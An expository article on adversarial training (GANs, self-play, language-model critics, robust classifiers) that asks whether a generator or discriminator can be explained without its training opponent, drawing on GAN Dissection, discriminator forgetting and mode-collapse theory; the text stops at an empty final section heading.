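# Why training one model against another makes both harder to explain

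## Adversarial training and what it means to explain a trained network

Adversarial training means training a model against an opponent whose objective is to make the model fail. Sometimes the opponent is a second neural network that learns at the same time. Researchers have trained image generators this way since 2014, game-playing programs for much longer, and language models more recently. In other cases the opponent is a fixed search procedure that looks for inputs the model gets wrong.

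Researchers usually study what a trained network computes by freezing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and analyzing it on its own. But when two networks train against each other, each one's parameters are shaped by thousands of earlier versions of the other. Those versions are lost unless someone saved checkpoints, which are copies of a network made during training. Whether the lost history matters for explaining either network depends on how the training worked and what kind of explanation researchers want.

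### From a fixed target to a game

A photo classifier is the ordinary case. Its designers collect examples $x$ with labels $y$, choose a loss function $L$ that measures how wrong an answer is, and adjust the parameters $\theta$ in small steps so that the average loss falls. The goal, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues write it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is to minimise

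$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(x,y,\theta)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the examples come from. Only $\theta$ moves. The photographs don't get harder because the classifier has got better. This doesn't make the classifier easy to explain (it usually isn't), but the data and the loss that shaped it are still there to look at afterwards.

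Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, put a second network where the fixed loss had been. In their design, the generative adversarial network or GAN, a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, say a picture. A discriminator $D$ receives a picture, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. A single value function scores the pair:

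$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first average is over real pictures and the second is over generated ones. Neither logarithm can exceed zero, so $V$ comes close to zero only when the discriminator gives real pictures scores near 1 and generated pictures scores near 0. Training the discriminator means maximising $V$, and training the generator means minimising it.

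If the discriminator scores every real picture 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, $V$ is about −0.21. If the generator improves until its pictures score 0.5, while the real ones stay at 0.9, $V$ drops to about −0.80. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, $V$ is $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, this last value is the solution of the game, and that the generator reaches it only by reproducing the distribution of the real data exactly.

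In practice the two networks take turns:

1. Draw a batch of noise, run it through the generator, and draw an equally large batch of real examples.
2. Hold the generator still and move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises $V$. Do this $k$ times, with new batches each time.
3. Draw new noise, hold the discriminator still, and move the generator's parameters one small step in the direction that lowers $V$.
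4. Go back to the beginning.

The experiments of 2014 used $k=1$, which takes the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite data set. Too many generator steps in a row make the generator turn many different noise inputs into the same picture. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, recommends updating both networks simultaneously, one step each. With either schedule, every update is based on a version of the other network that the next update will replace.

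In the third step, the gradient passes through the discriminator before it reaches the generator. Backpropagation first computes how a change in each pixel would change the discriminator's score, then how the generator's parameters should change to produce those pixels. The generator never receives a real picture, so whatever it learns about the world comes through the discriminator. *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (2025), a study of GANs that generate speech, counts this lack of access to the training data as an advantage for modelling how people acquire language, since the generator can overgeneralise in informative ways.

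Early in training, the generated pictures are so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects them, and the generator's gradient nearly vanishes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator should maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. For a picture that scores 0.01, the slope at the input to the discriminator's final logistic unit has size 0.01 under the original objective and 0.99 under the replacement. However, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out, the two networks' losses no longer sum to zero after this change, and no single value function describes the game.

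The tutorial calls adversarial training a game rather than an optimisation problem because each network's loss depends on both sets of parameters, while each network's updates change only its own. The solution is therefore a Nash equilibrium rather than a low point of a known function. Here, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of parameter settings at which neither network can lower its own loss by making a small change to its own parameters, so the definition of a finished generator includes a discriminator.

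At the ideal solution, the generator can be described without mentioning a discriminator, because it reproduces the data distribution. But the convergence proof assumes that updates are made directly to probability distributions. Real training updates network parameters, and the tutorial is clear that the proof doesn't carry over. A real generator stops short of the ideal, and where it stops may well depend on the discriminator it was trained against.

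The word "adversarial" can be slightly misleading here. The same tutorial says the discriminator can equally be seen as a teacher that estimates how real and generated data differ and passes the estimate to the generator. Both descriptions involve co-adaptation, in which two networks change in response to each other during training.

### Four arrangements

GANs are one of several ways to train a model against an opponent. These methods are all called "adversarial", but they differ in ways that matter for explaining the trained models.

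After training a generator and a discriminator together, people often keep only one, and the intended use determines which network needs explaining and which only helped train the other. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, describes the discriminator as a moving, adaptive measure of the gap between real and generated samples that is no longer needed once training ends. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the opposite purpose, in which the generator's misleading images serve to make better discriminators.

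In **self-play**, a player trains against current or earlier copies of itself. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to also include separate counterparts that evolve together. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, traces the method from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, through programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The training adversary, meaning the opponent a model faces while it learns, varies between systems. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Go program AlphaGo refined its policy network, the part that picks moves, against randomly selected past versions. Its successor AlphaGo Zero generated games with the best network so far, which a new network replaced only if it won more than 55 percent of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped that check and always played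 with its newest network, so its adversary was close to a copy of itself.

A **language model against a learned critic** is the newest of the four. A critic is a learned model whose judgement of another model's output is used as reward to train that other model. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to solve mathematics problems and a second to mark each short slice of the solution as sound or unsound. The solver is rewarded for a correct final answer and for the share of slices that pass. The critic's reward uses the GAN formula, with slices of reference solutions in place of real pictures, and adds a term for agreement between its marks and the correctness of the final answer. The two models are only mildly opposed, because both gain reward when judgements of the reasoning line up with correct answers.

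*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) goes further and uses one language model for both roles. As the writer, the model answers a question. As the critic, it tries to tell which of two answers came from a human expert. The critic earns a reward for picking the expert's answer, and the writer earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. If the critic declares a tie, each role earns a set amount. It is then unclear what it would mean to explain one network without the other, because a single network performs both roles.

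Not every critic keeps learning. A reward model is a critic that gives a score, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the common practice of freezing it while the language model trains, which keeps the objective stationary. (That paper reserves the word "critic" for a network that predicts future reward.) A language model trained against a frozen reward model is much nearer to the photo classifier than to a GAN, because its target stays fixed, even though that target was itself produced by training.

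The last arrangement, a **classifier against a fixed search**, has only one learning network in it. Image classifiers are notoriously easy to mislead with changes too small for people to notice. Mądry and colleagues proposed training on the worst such change. For a single picture $x$ with label $y$, the worst loss is

$$W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(x+\delta,y,\theta),$$

and training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average of $W_{\theta}$ over all the examples as small as possible. Here $\delta$ is a change to the picture and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted changes, for instance those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. To find a bad $\delta$, the search starts at a random point near the original picture, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the permitted set if it has strayed outside, and repeats.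 The classifier then trains on the altered picture.

Adversarial training has the same min-max form as a GAN, but the opponent has no parameters of its own. It is a search that starts afresh on each picture and uses the classifier's gradients to choose its directions. The attacks therefore change as the classifier changes, but nothing carries over from one search to the next. Anyone who has the finished classifier and knows the search settings can run the same kind of opponent again, whereas a discriminator that nobody saved can't be rerun. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns that a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the search missed a better perturbation.

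### What an explanation might be

People who ask for an explanation of a network may want to know *why it gave a particular output*. For a classifier or a discriminator, a common answer is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the score. These explanations can be fragile, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that small changes to an input can greatly alter the explanation without changing the prediction. They are also less informative for a generator, because its input is noise, and knowing which noise value mattered most doesn't help anyone understand the output.

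Critics that write sentences seem to do better, because their output can include reasons for the mark. In Liu and colleagues' system, the critic writes a brief analysis, then the mark, then a rationale. Because the rationale comes after the mark, it cannot have produced the mark, even if it sounds sensible.

Someone else may want to know *which features the network represents*. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes internally, such as the presence of a tree in a picture or a threatened piece on a board. This question concerns the whole network rather than one output, and researchers have two main tools for answering it.

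A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to test whether they carry a given piece of information. To test whether a discriminator's activations carry information about trees, researchers freeze the discriminator, record its activations on many labelled pictures, and train the probe to predict "tree" or "no tree" from those activations alone. High accuracy on new pictures shows that the information is present, but not that the discriminator uses it. A powerful enough probe may also compute information that the network never made explicit.

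An intervention directly tests whether a network uses certain internal units by changing them and observing the effect on the output. GAN Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this for image generators. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes the method's two phases. The method first looks for units whose activity matches the region that an object, such as a tree, occupies in the generated image. It then forces those units off and on, compares how much of the object appears in each version, and averages the difference over many locations and images. If more trees appear with the units on than with them off, the units help cause the generator to produce trees.

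A third request is for a forecast of what the network will do in situations it hasn't met. Speech researchers trained a GAN on words with and without reduplication, a grammatical pattern in which a word repeats part of itself as a prefix, and held back the reduplicated forms of some words. *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* reports that the trained network could produce the prefix for a word that had never carried it in training. Anyone who had explained the network as a store of memorised sounds would have predicted that it couldn't. For a network that learned in competition, new situations also include new opponents, which may be a harder test.

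Once training is over, a generated picture depends only on the generator's weights and the noise, so a full causal explanation of the picture need not mention the discriminator. But explaining why the generator learned some features and not others probably does require mentioning it. Success with one kind of explanation doesn't guarantee success with the other, and some of the disagreement in this area comes from people answering different questions.

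### Where the views part

Some researchers argue that neither network can be understood without the other, because each developed in response to the other's behaviour. Others treat a trained network as a complete object that can be inspected and tested without reference to its former opponent. Some research also suggests that training against an adversary makes a model easier to explain, because it removes fragile or tangled features that ordinary training leaves in place.

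Kahng, Thorat and colleagues (2018) come close to arguing for joint explanation in *GAN Lab*, an interactive teaching tool built on the premise that learners must understand how the generator and discriminator affect each other, as well as what each one does. But their subject was the training process, and one can accept their premise and still think that the finished generator can be explained on its own. *GAN Dissection* and the speech research proceed as if it can. They provide evidence that studying it separately works, but don't argue for this as a general position.

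*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reviews reasons to think that adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret. Earlier work had linked adversarial training to more interpretable gradients and to less superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Less overlap may make the learned computations easier to isolate. But as the paper's title indicates, simpler representations and smaller circuits (the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour) don't always go together. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, adversarial training often improves interpretability in image classification but can reduce it for other kinds of data. Most of this evidence also concerns classifiers trained against a fixed search procedure, so extending it to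 two networks that learn together requires further argument.

The views lead to different predictions, several of which experiments can test. If a trained network is a complete object, probes and interventions on the frozen weights should be enough, and the opponent's checkpoints should add little. If the two networks are inseparable, a generator's convincing output may be poor evidence of what it learned from its discriminator, and a player may do badly in cross-play, against opponents it never trained with. A model that has learned to hide information from its training adversary may still contain it, and a new adversary trained from scratch against the frozen model could recover it. If competition favours clean features, players that learned through self-play should form concepts that human players recognise. By the same reasoning, prover-verifier games, which train a model to write solutions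 that a learned verifier can check, should improve legibility, meaning how easily a human reader can tell whether a solution is correct.

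## The view that neither network can be explained without the other

The argument for explaining the two networks together is easier to make for the discriminator, because the correct answers to its task depend on what the generator currently produces. The argument is less direct for the generator, and depends on how much a discriminator of limited size can detect.

Few authors state the view outright. Kahng and colleagues come close. *Current status, application, and challenges of the interpretability of generative adversarial network*, a review by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), also comes close, describing how the two models learn from each other as a major concern of people who build and use GANs. Most of the work below only supplies evidence. Several of the researchers wanted to make GANs train better and took no position on how to explain them.

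### A score that depends on the other network

Take any picture $x$, and write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for its frequency in the real data and $p_g(x)$ for its frequency among the generator's pictures. Its contribution to the value function $V$ is

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x)).$$

While the generator stays still, the best discriminator gives $x$ the score that makes this contribution as large as possible. The slope with respect to $D(x)$ is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x)-p_g(x)/(1-D(x))$. It is positive for low scores, negative for high ones, and zero at

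$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula in 2014 for a discriminator that can set each picture's score independently, which no real network can fully do.

Suppose that 70 percent of the real pictures show cats and 30 percent show dogs, and that every generated cat or dog is a perfect likeness. If the generator makes the two equally often, the best score for a cat is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 0.583, and the best score for a dog is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. Other mixtures give other scores:

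| What the generator makes | Best score for a cat | Best score for a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 50% cats, 50% dogs | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| 90% cats, 10% dogs | 0.438 | 0.750 |
| 70% cats, 30% dogs | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the first row, the dog scores lower only because the generator makes too many dogs. In the second, the generator makes too few and the dog scores higher, although the pictures are the same. Someone who had only the first discriminator could measure its scores accurately but would probably conclude, wrongly, that the dogs look fake.

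In the last row the generator matches the data, and the score carries no information about the pictures. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (Chen, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) points out that a discriminator can output 0.5 for everything without representing the pictures in any meaningful way.

That argument covers only the end point, which real training doesn't reach. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (Mao, Tan and colleagues, 2020) extends it to every stage of training. Its proof assumes that the two networks take turns and that each one reaches its optimum at every turn. If the discriminator's scores are frozen at 0.583 for cats and 0.375 for dogs, a generator that optimises fully should make only cats. The next optimal discriminator then scores cats at 0.412 and dogs at 1, so the generator should switch entirely to dogs, and so on without end. This is a form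 of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow part of what the data contain. Under these assumptions, the only way to avoid it is for the ratio $p_g(x)/p_{\text{data}}(x)$ to be the same for every real picture, which makes $D^*$ the same for every real picture too, long before training ends.

A discriminator computes a list of features $f(x)$, combines them with a row of weights $A$, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If all real pictures get the same score, $Af(x)$ must be the same for all of them, so their features can differ only in directions that $A$ maps to zero. In the networks that Mao and colleagues tested, $f(x)$ has 128 numbers and $A$ reduces them to one, so the features of real pictures can differ in 127 of the 128 dimensions. But nothing in the training objective makes them differ, so a discriminator that succeeds at its task may or may not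 represent cats and dogs separately.

The assumptions are strong. Real GANs take one small step at a time and never get near an optimum in any round, and many that look successful have partly collapsed. Mao and colleagues also drew a more optimistic conclusion from their proof than the joint view would suggest. Because the proof allows diverse features, they concluded that a discriminator can be worth reusing for other tasks.

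Their experiment gives some support to both readings. They trained a GAN with several generators, a discriminator, and a classifier that predicted which generator had made each picture. Then they froze the features of the discriminator and the classifier and trained a new output layer on each to recognise handwritten digits. When the two networks shared all their feature layers, both sets of features gave 95.9 percent accuracy. When they shared none, the discriminator's features gave 93.1 percent and the classifier's 95.8. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the gap grew to 6.6 percentage points with only two layers separated. The discriminator's features were worse but still useful, and other researchers have also found useful features in discriminators.

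### Classifiers that know only one generator

A network trained to separate real pictures from one generator's output may learn features that have more to do with that generator than with realism. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* For each of several dozen image generators, they trained a separate classifier on 45,000 real pictures and 45,000 from that generator. They then gave each classifier pictures from generators that were not in its training data.

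With human faces, the classifiers caught 99.5 percent of the fakes from their own generator and 0.03 percent of those from the others. With CIFAR-10 pictures, the figures were 96.5 and 31.0 percent. Guessing would have caught about half. Ristori and colleagues infer that these classifiers label images "real" by default and "fake" only when they detect the flaws that their own generator leaves behind.

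Some classifiers, however, caught a fair share of other generators' pictures. Most of these classifiers were trained on good generators, whose output fooled people more than a quarter of the time. Perhaps a classifier has to learn more general features when its generator's pictures have few obvious flaws.

The study also made saliency maps to explain the classifiers' answers, and these maps in effect helped measure the generators. Their strength, combined with the classifier's accuracy, correlated with how often people mistook a generator's pictures for real ones. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96 on the four data sets.

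However, each of these classifiers learned from the output of one finished generator instead of training alongside it, and many of the generators weren't GANs. The result therefore supports the joint view only by analogy. A GAN's discriminator trains against thousands of successive versions of its generator, which might lead it to learn broader features. It might also stop detecting the old version's artefacts each time it learns the new one's.

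### What the discriminator forgets

There is good evidence for the second possibility. Neural networks that learn a series of tasks tend to lose the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, argue that a discriminator has the same problem even when the real data never change, because each new version of the generator is a new task for it. The discriminator forgets more when successive versions differ more.

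Chen and colleagues found that a GAN's discriminator picked up information about the classes of its training images and later lost it. They trained the GAN for a million steps on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, without giving it the labels. Every 100,000 steps, they trained a probe on the discriminator's last layer to predict what each photograph showed. The probe's accuracy rose for the first 500,000 steps and then fell.

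Their explanation is that training does not preserve discriminator features that no longer help. While the generator still gets the overall structure of pictures wrong, the discriminator can do well by representing that structure. Once the generator has fixed this, the remaining differences from real pictures may be in fine texture, and the features for overall structure are no longer useful.

According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018), once a discriminator has forgotten how to recognise an old kind of fake, the generator can return to producing it. The two networks can then cycle, each beating the other's latest version.

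The final weights therefore don't show how the two networks shaped each other during training. Suppose a generator learned to draw dogs around step 400,000, using gradients from a discriminator that represented dogs clearly. By step 1,000,000, the discriminator may have lost that representation while the generator still draws dogs. A probe of the final discriminator would then wrongly suggest that it had little to do with the generator learning to draw them. Correcting this would require a checkpoint from around step 400,000.

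Designers can reduce the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) lists several remedies, including penalties on the discriminator's gradients and methods from research on learning tasks in sequence. Chen and colleagues gave the discriminator a second task, predicting whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It learned this task from real pictures only, so the features it needed didn't depend on how good the generator was. With the extra task, the decline in class information disappeared.

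This is a problem for a strict version of the joint view. If adding one loss term makes the discriminator's features more stable and less dependent on the generator, then the degree of dependence varies with the training objective. Explaining discriminators from two different GANs may therefore require quite different amounts of training history.

### How much variety a discriminator can demand

So far the argument has mostly concerned the discriminator. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) consider the generator, asking what it has to do to satisfy a discriminator of limited size.

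The answer is less than one might hope. A discriminator with $p$ parameters can compute only so many meaningfully different functions. If someone draws a large enough random sample of real pictures, every one of those functions will have nearly the same average on the sample as on the full data. A generator that produced only the pictures in the sample, over and over, would therefore look almost perfect to any discriminator of that size. To bring the training objective within $\epsilon$ of its best value, the generator needs a number of distinct pictures that grows roughly as

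$$\frac{p\log p}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving the required gap makes the number about four times larger, but it stays finite, while the possible pictures of human faces are practically unlimited. Other measures of distance give very different results. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and $\log 2$, its largest possible value, for distributions that don't overlap. When Arora and colleagues compared a smooth bell-shaped distribution with a finite sample from it, the divergence was $\log 2$ however large the sample.

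The theorem shows only that such a generator could exist. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tests whether training produces one, using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half, although a year has 365 days. In general, if a source has $N$ equally likely outputs, a sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ is quite likely to contain a repeat, so the sample size at which repeats appear gives an estimate of $N$.

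The test works like this:

1. Generate a batch of $s$ pictures.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any would pass as duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If duplicates turn up about half the time, the generator has roughly $s^2$ distinct pictures.

When a standard GAN trained on celebrity faces generated batches of about 400 images, at least half of the batches contained duplicates. That suggests it could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set. The duplicates weren't copies of training photographs, so the generator hadn't just memorised those. A different design, which trains an encoder alongside the generator, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests around a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, batches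 of 50 were enough to produce duplicate cars and duplicate frogs at that rate, which implies about 2,500 distinct pictures of each.

The test can wrongly suggest that a generator lacks variety. A generator that made one particular picture 10 percent of the time and never repeated any other would fail with a batch of 20. Arora and Zhang reply that this repetition would also be a fault, which is fair, but it's a different fault from a lack of variety.

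Arora and Zhang's most useful experiment for the joint view tested eight sizes of discriminator and kept the other settings fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces the generator could produce grew nearly in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test, but it suggests that the variety in a generator's output partly reflects how much the discriminator was able to check, which nobody could learn by inspecting the generator alone.

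Theorists soon extended both of these 2017 results. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) shows that adding an encoder to the training objective doesn't rule out mode collapse either. But *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) proves that a discriminator of moderate size can rule it out if its architecture suits the family of generators it is trained against. For simple bell-shaped distributions, a discriminator with a single layer is enough. For generators whose computation can be reversed, a special discriminator with one more layer than the generator is enough. Bai and colleagues suspect that real GANs lack variety because training doesn't reach the best solution.

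This shows that poor variety is not inevitable. But the guarantee applies to a matched pair of architectures, so an explanation of why a generator covers its data would still have to mention both. That joint explanation would need only the discriminator's design and some assurance that training went well, not any checkpoints.

### The galaxy that wasn't the problem

Galaxies often overlap in telescope images, and astronomers have used a GAN to separate them. *Interpreting Galaxy Deblender GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (2020) describes discussions with astronomers who found the discriminator the most confusing part of the system.

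The paper doesn't quote their reasons, but its account of the tools suggests some. The discriminator produces only a single probability, not galaxies, and earlier work on explaining GANs had tended to leave it out. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular method for explaining classifiers, didn't fit the discriminator because it starts from the score of the winning class, and a discriminator has no set of classes to choose from. The method works backwards from that score, dividing each unit's share among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share.

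The researchers therefore made two maps from the one score. For real images, they mapped the pixels that raised the score, and for generated images, the pixels that lowered it. They then made the second kind of map for the same galaxy at early, middle and late points in training. Although the discriminator's scores barely changed (0.001, 0.001 and 0.003), the maps showed that the generator had improved. Early on, it had reproduced only the bright centre of the galaxy, with a broad ring of score-lowering pixels around it. By the end, the ring was thin and faint.

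In some failed training runs, the map for real images showed a faint rectangle in what should have been empty sky. It appeared because the data-preparation software, after shifting or rotating an image, had filled the gaps with zeros, which are pure black, while the real sky is only nearly black. People couldn't see the edge between the two, but the discriminator had learned to classify an image as real if the edge was there, so it could reject any generated galaxy without it, however realistic. The researchers replaced the zeros with random noise that resembled the real background, and the problem went away.

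This case is probably the best practical argument for studying both networks. The generator's pictures were worse than they should have been because of a tendency in the discriminator. Studying the generator's units could have shown what it was generating, but not why its training had stalled.

### What co-adaptation adds

Ordinary networks are opaque too, so a sceptic could say that most of this evidence has little to do with competition. An ordinary galaxy classifier would have learned the black edge just as readily if the edge had correlated with one of its labels. Ristori and colleagues' classifiers relied on the artefacts of generators that never adapted to them.

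A network can also forget without an opponent. Chen and colleagues showed this with a plain classifier trained to pick out one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine, with a new class every 1,000 steps. When the cycle of ten classes started again, the classifier did no better than it had the first time. Even without an opponent, no classifier can be fully understood without its training data.

That leaves the feedback loop. In the CIFAR-10 demonstration, the experimenters chose the order of the tasks and could repeat it with any other network. In a GAN, the discriminator's next task depends on what it has just learned, because its gradient determines how the generator changes. Small early differences can therefore alter the later tasks and the outcome of training. Networks that learn to encrypt messages together can also reach different outcomes, since many codes would work equally well.

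The loop affects the two networks differently. The generator affects the discriminator only through the pictures it makes. If a second discriminator started from the same weights and received the same real and generated pictures in the same order, it would end up with the same weights, apart from rounding errors, even with no generator responding to it. So a complete record of the pictures could replace the generator in any explanation of how the discriminator developed. For a run like Chen and colleagues' on ImageNet, with a million steps and batches of 64, that record would include roughly 64 million generated pictures.

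The generator is harder to explain apart from the discriminator. It learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator's weights, and a record of pictures and scores doesn't contain those gradients. To retrace how the generator developed, someone would need a copy of the discriminator from every update or would have to rerun the training.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how much the discriminator is affected by the order in which it sees the generated pictures. Researchers would save all the pictures from training, shuffle them, and train a second discriminator on the shuffled set. If probes found the same features in both discriminators, the original would be an ordinary classifier with an unusual training set, and the joint view would be much weaker for discriminators than for generators. If the features differed, the full set of generated pictures wouldn't be enough to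 explain the original discriminator.

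## The view that each network can be explained by itself

On this view, researchers can study a finished generator or discriminator with the tools they would use on any other network, and how it was trained is a separate question. The case for the view rests on results, which have been rather good for generators. There is less evidence for discriminators, and some of the methods need the generator's pictures, so they don't explain the discriminator by itself.

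### Finding the units that draw an object

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied Progressive GANs trained on photographs of churches, bedrooms, kitchens and other scenes. A middle layer of each GAN's generator has 512 units, and each unit produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how active the unit is at each place in the picture.

A probe would have been of little use here. The activations of a middle layer determine the whole picture, so information about any visible tree must be in there somewhere. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether particular units correspond to trees, or whether trees depend on a pattern spread over all the units. Their method first looks for matches:

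1. Generate a picture and record one unit's activation map.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture and keep only the places where the activation exceeds a threshold.
3. Run a separate segmentation network on the picture, which labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes (and also recognises some object parts and materials).
4. Measure how well the unit's region overlaps with the region of each class, over a sample of 1,000 pictures.

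The score for unit $u$ and class $c$ is the intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|A_u\cap B_c|}{\mathbb{E}\,|A_u\cup B_c|},$$

where $A_u$ is the unit's region, $B_c$ is the region labelled as that class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. If a unit covers 300 pixels, a sofa covers 500, and they share 200, the union is 600 pixels and the score is 0.33. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, angle and clutter. A unit could count as a match with a score just above 0.05, which is a lenient standard.

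The units near the noise input matched almost no objects. Those in layers 4 to 7 matched many objects and parts of objects, and those from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe what each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator highlighted. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. So the labels are mostly sound where people agree on a description, but people did not agree on one for about 60 percent of the units.

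To test whether a set of units $U$ helps to draw an object, Bau and colleagues forced the units to zero, then to a value typical of places where the object appears, and measured the difference:

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})].$$

Here $s_c$ records where the segmentation network finds class $c$ in the picture. Trying every set of units would take too long, so an optimisation procedure gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to increase $\delta$, and penalised large weights. The 20 units with the highest weights formed the set.

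In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. The same method shrank tables and chairs but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room.

When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a location on a building in a church scene, a door appeared there, with a size, angle and style that suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door. Later layers suppressed it, and the researchers couldn't explain how. Someone who knew only that these were the door units would have predicted a door in the sky, so correctly labeling a set of units isn't always enough to predict what happens when they are switched on.

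The most practical result was a way to reduce visible flaws. In about ten minutes, a person could look through the pictures that most activated each unit and pick out 20 units associated with artefacts. Switching those units off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of the gap between generated and real pictures, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired pictures more realistic 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for the random change. The tests used pictures that strongly activated the artefact units, so the average gain over all the generator's output was presumably smaller. The repair did not require the discriminator or a theory of why the flaws had developed.

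### What a generator leaves out

Looking at units shows what a generator can draw. A year later, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for what was missing. They ran the segmentation network on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones, and compared how many pixels each class of object covered. A single number summarises the differences:

$$\text{FSD}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_t\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right).$$

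The vectors $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ hold the average pixel count for each class in the generated and real pictures, and the matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how the counts vary together. For bedrooms, an older design called WGAN-GP scored 428.4, a Progressive GAN 85.2, and the newer StyleGAN 22.6. Two samples of real bedrooms scored 5.57 against each other, so sampling noise explains only part of StyleGAN's score. Its bedrooms had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

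Statistics like these can't show what the generator does in a scene where the missing object belongs. To find out, Bau and colleagues took a real photograph and looked for the closest picture the generator could make. A direct search over noise inputs failed on a generator with 15 layers, so they split the generator into a few early layers and a later part, $G_f$, and searched over the input to $G_f$. $G_f$ can make any picture the whole generator can, so if $G_f$ can't reproduce an object, the whole generator can't either.

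The search started from an estimate by a network trained to run the generator backwards, then made small adjustments to the early layers' outputs. Reconstructions of pictures that the generator itself had made were almost perfect. When it reconstructed real photographs of churches, the generator left out large human figures and fences rather than drawing them badly, and filled the space as if they had never been there. Given a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, a bedroom generator produced something like a bed with a white sheet.

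This is quite strong evidence, though it depends on how well the search works. Success on generated pictures doesn't prove that the search would find the best reconstruction of a photograph that looks very different from them.

Neither test involves a discriminator, though both need real photographs for comparison, as a test of an ordinary classifier would. But Bau and colleagues end by asking why a generator omits some classes that are more common in the data than others it does draw, and their methods don't answer this. In the church photographs, for example, people are more common than fountains.

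### Looking inside the discriminator

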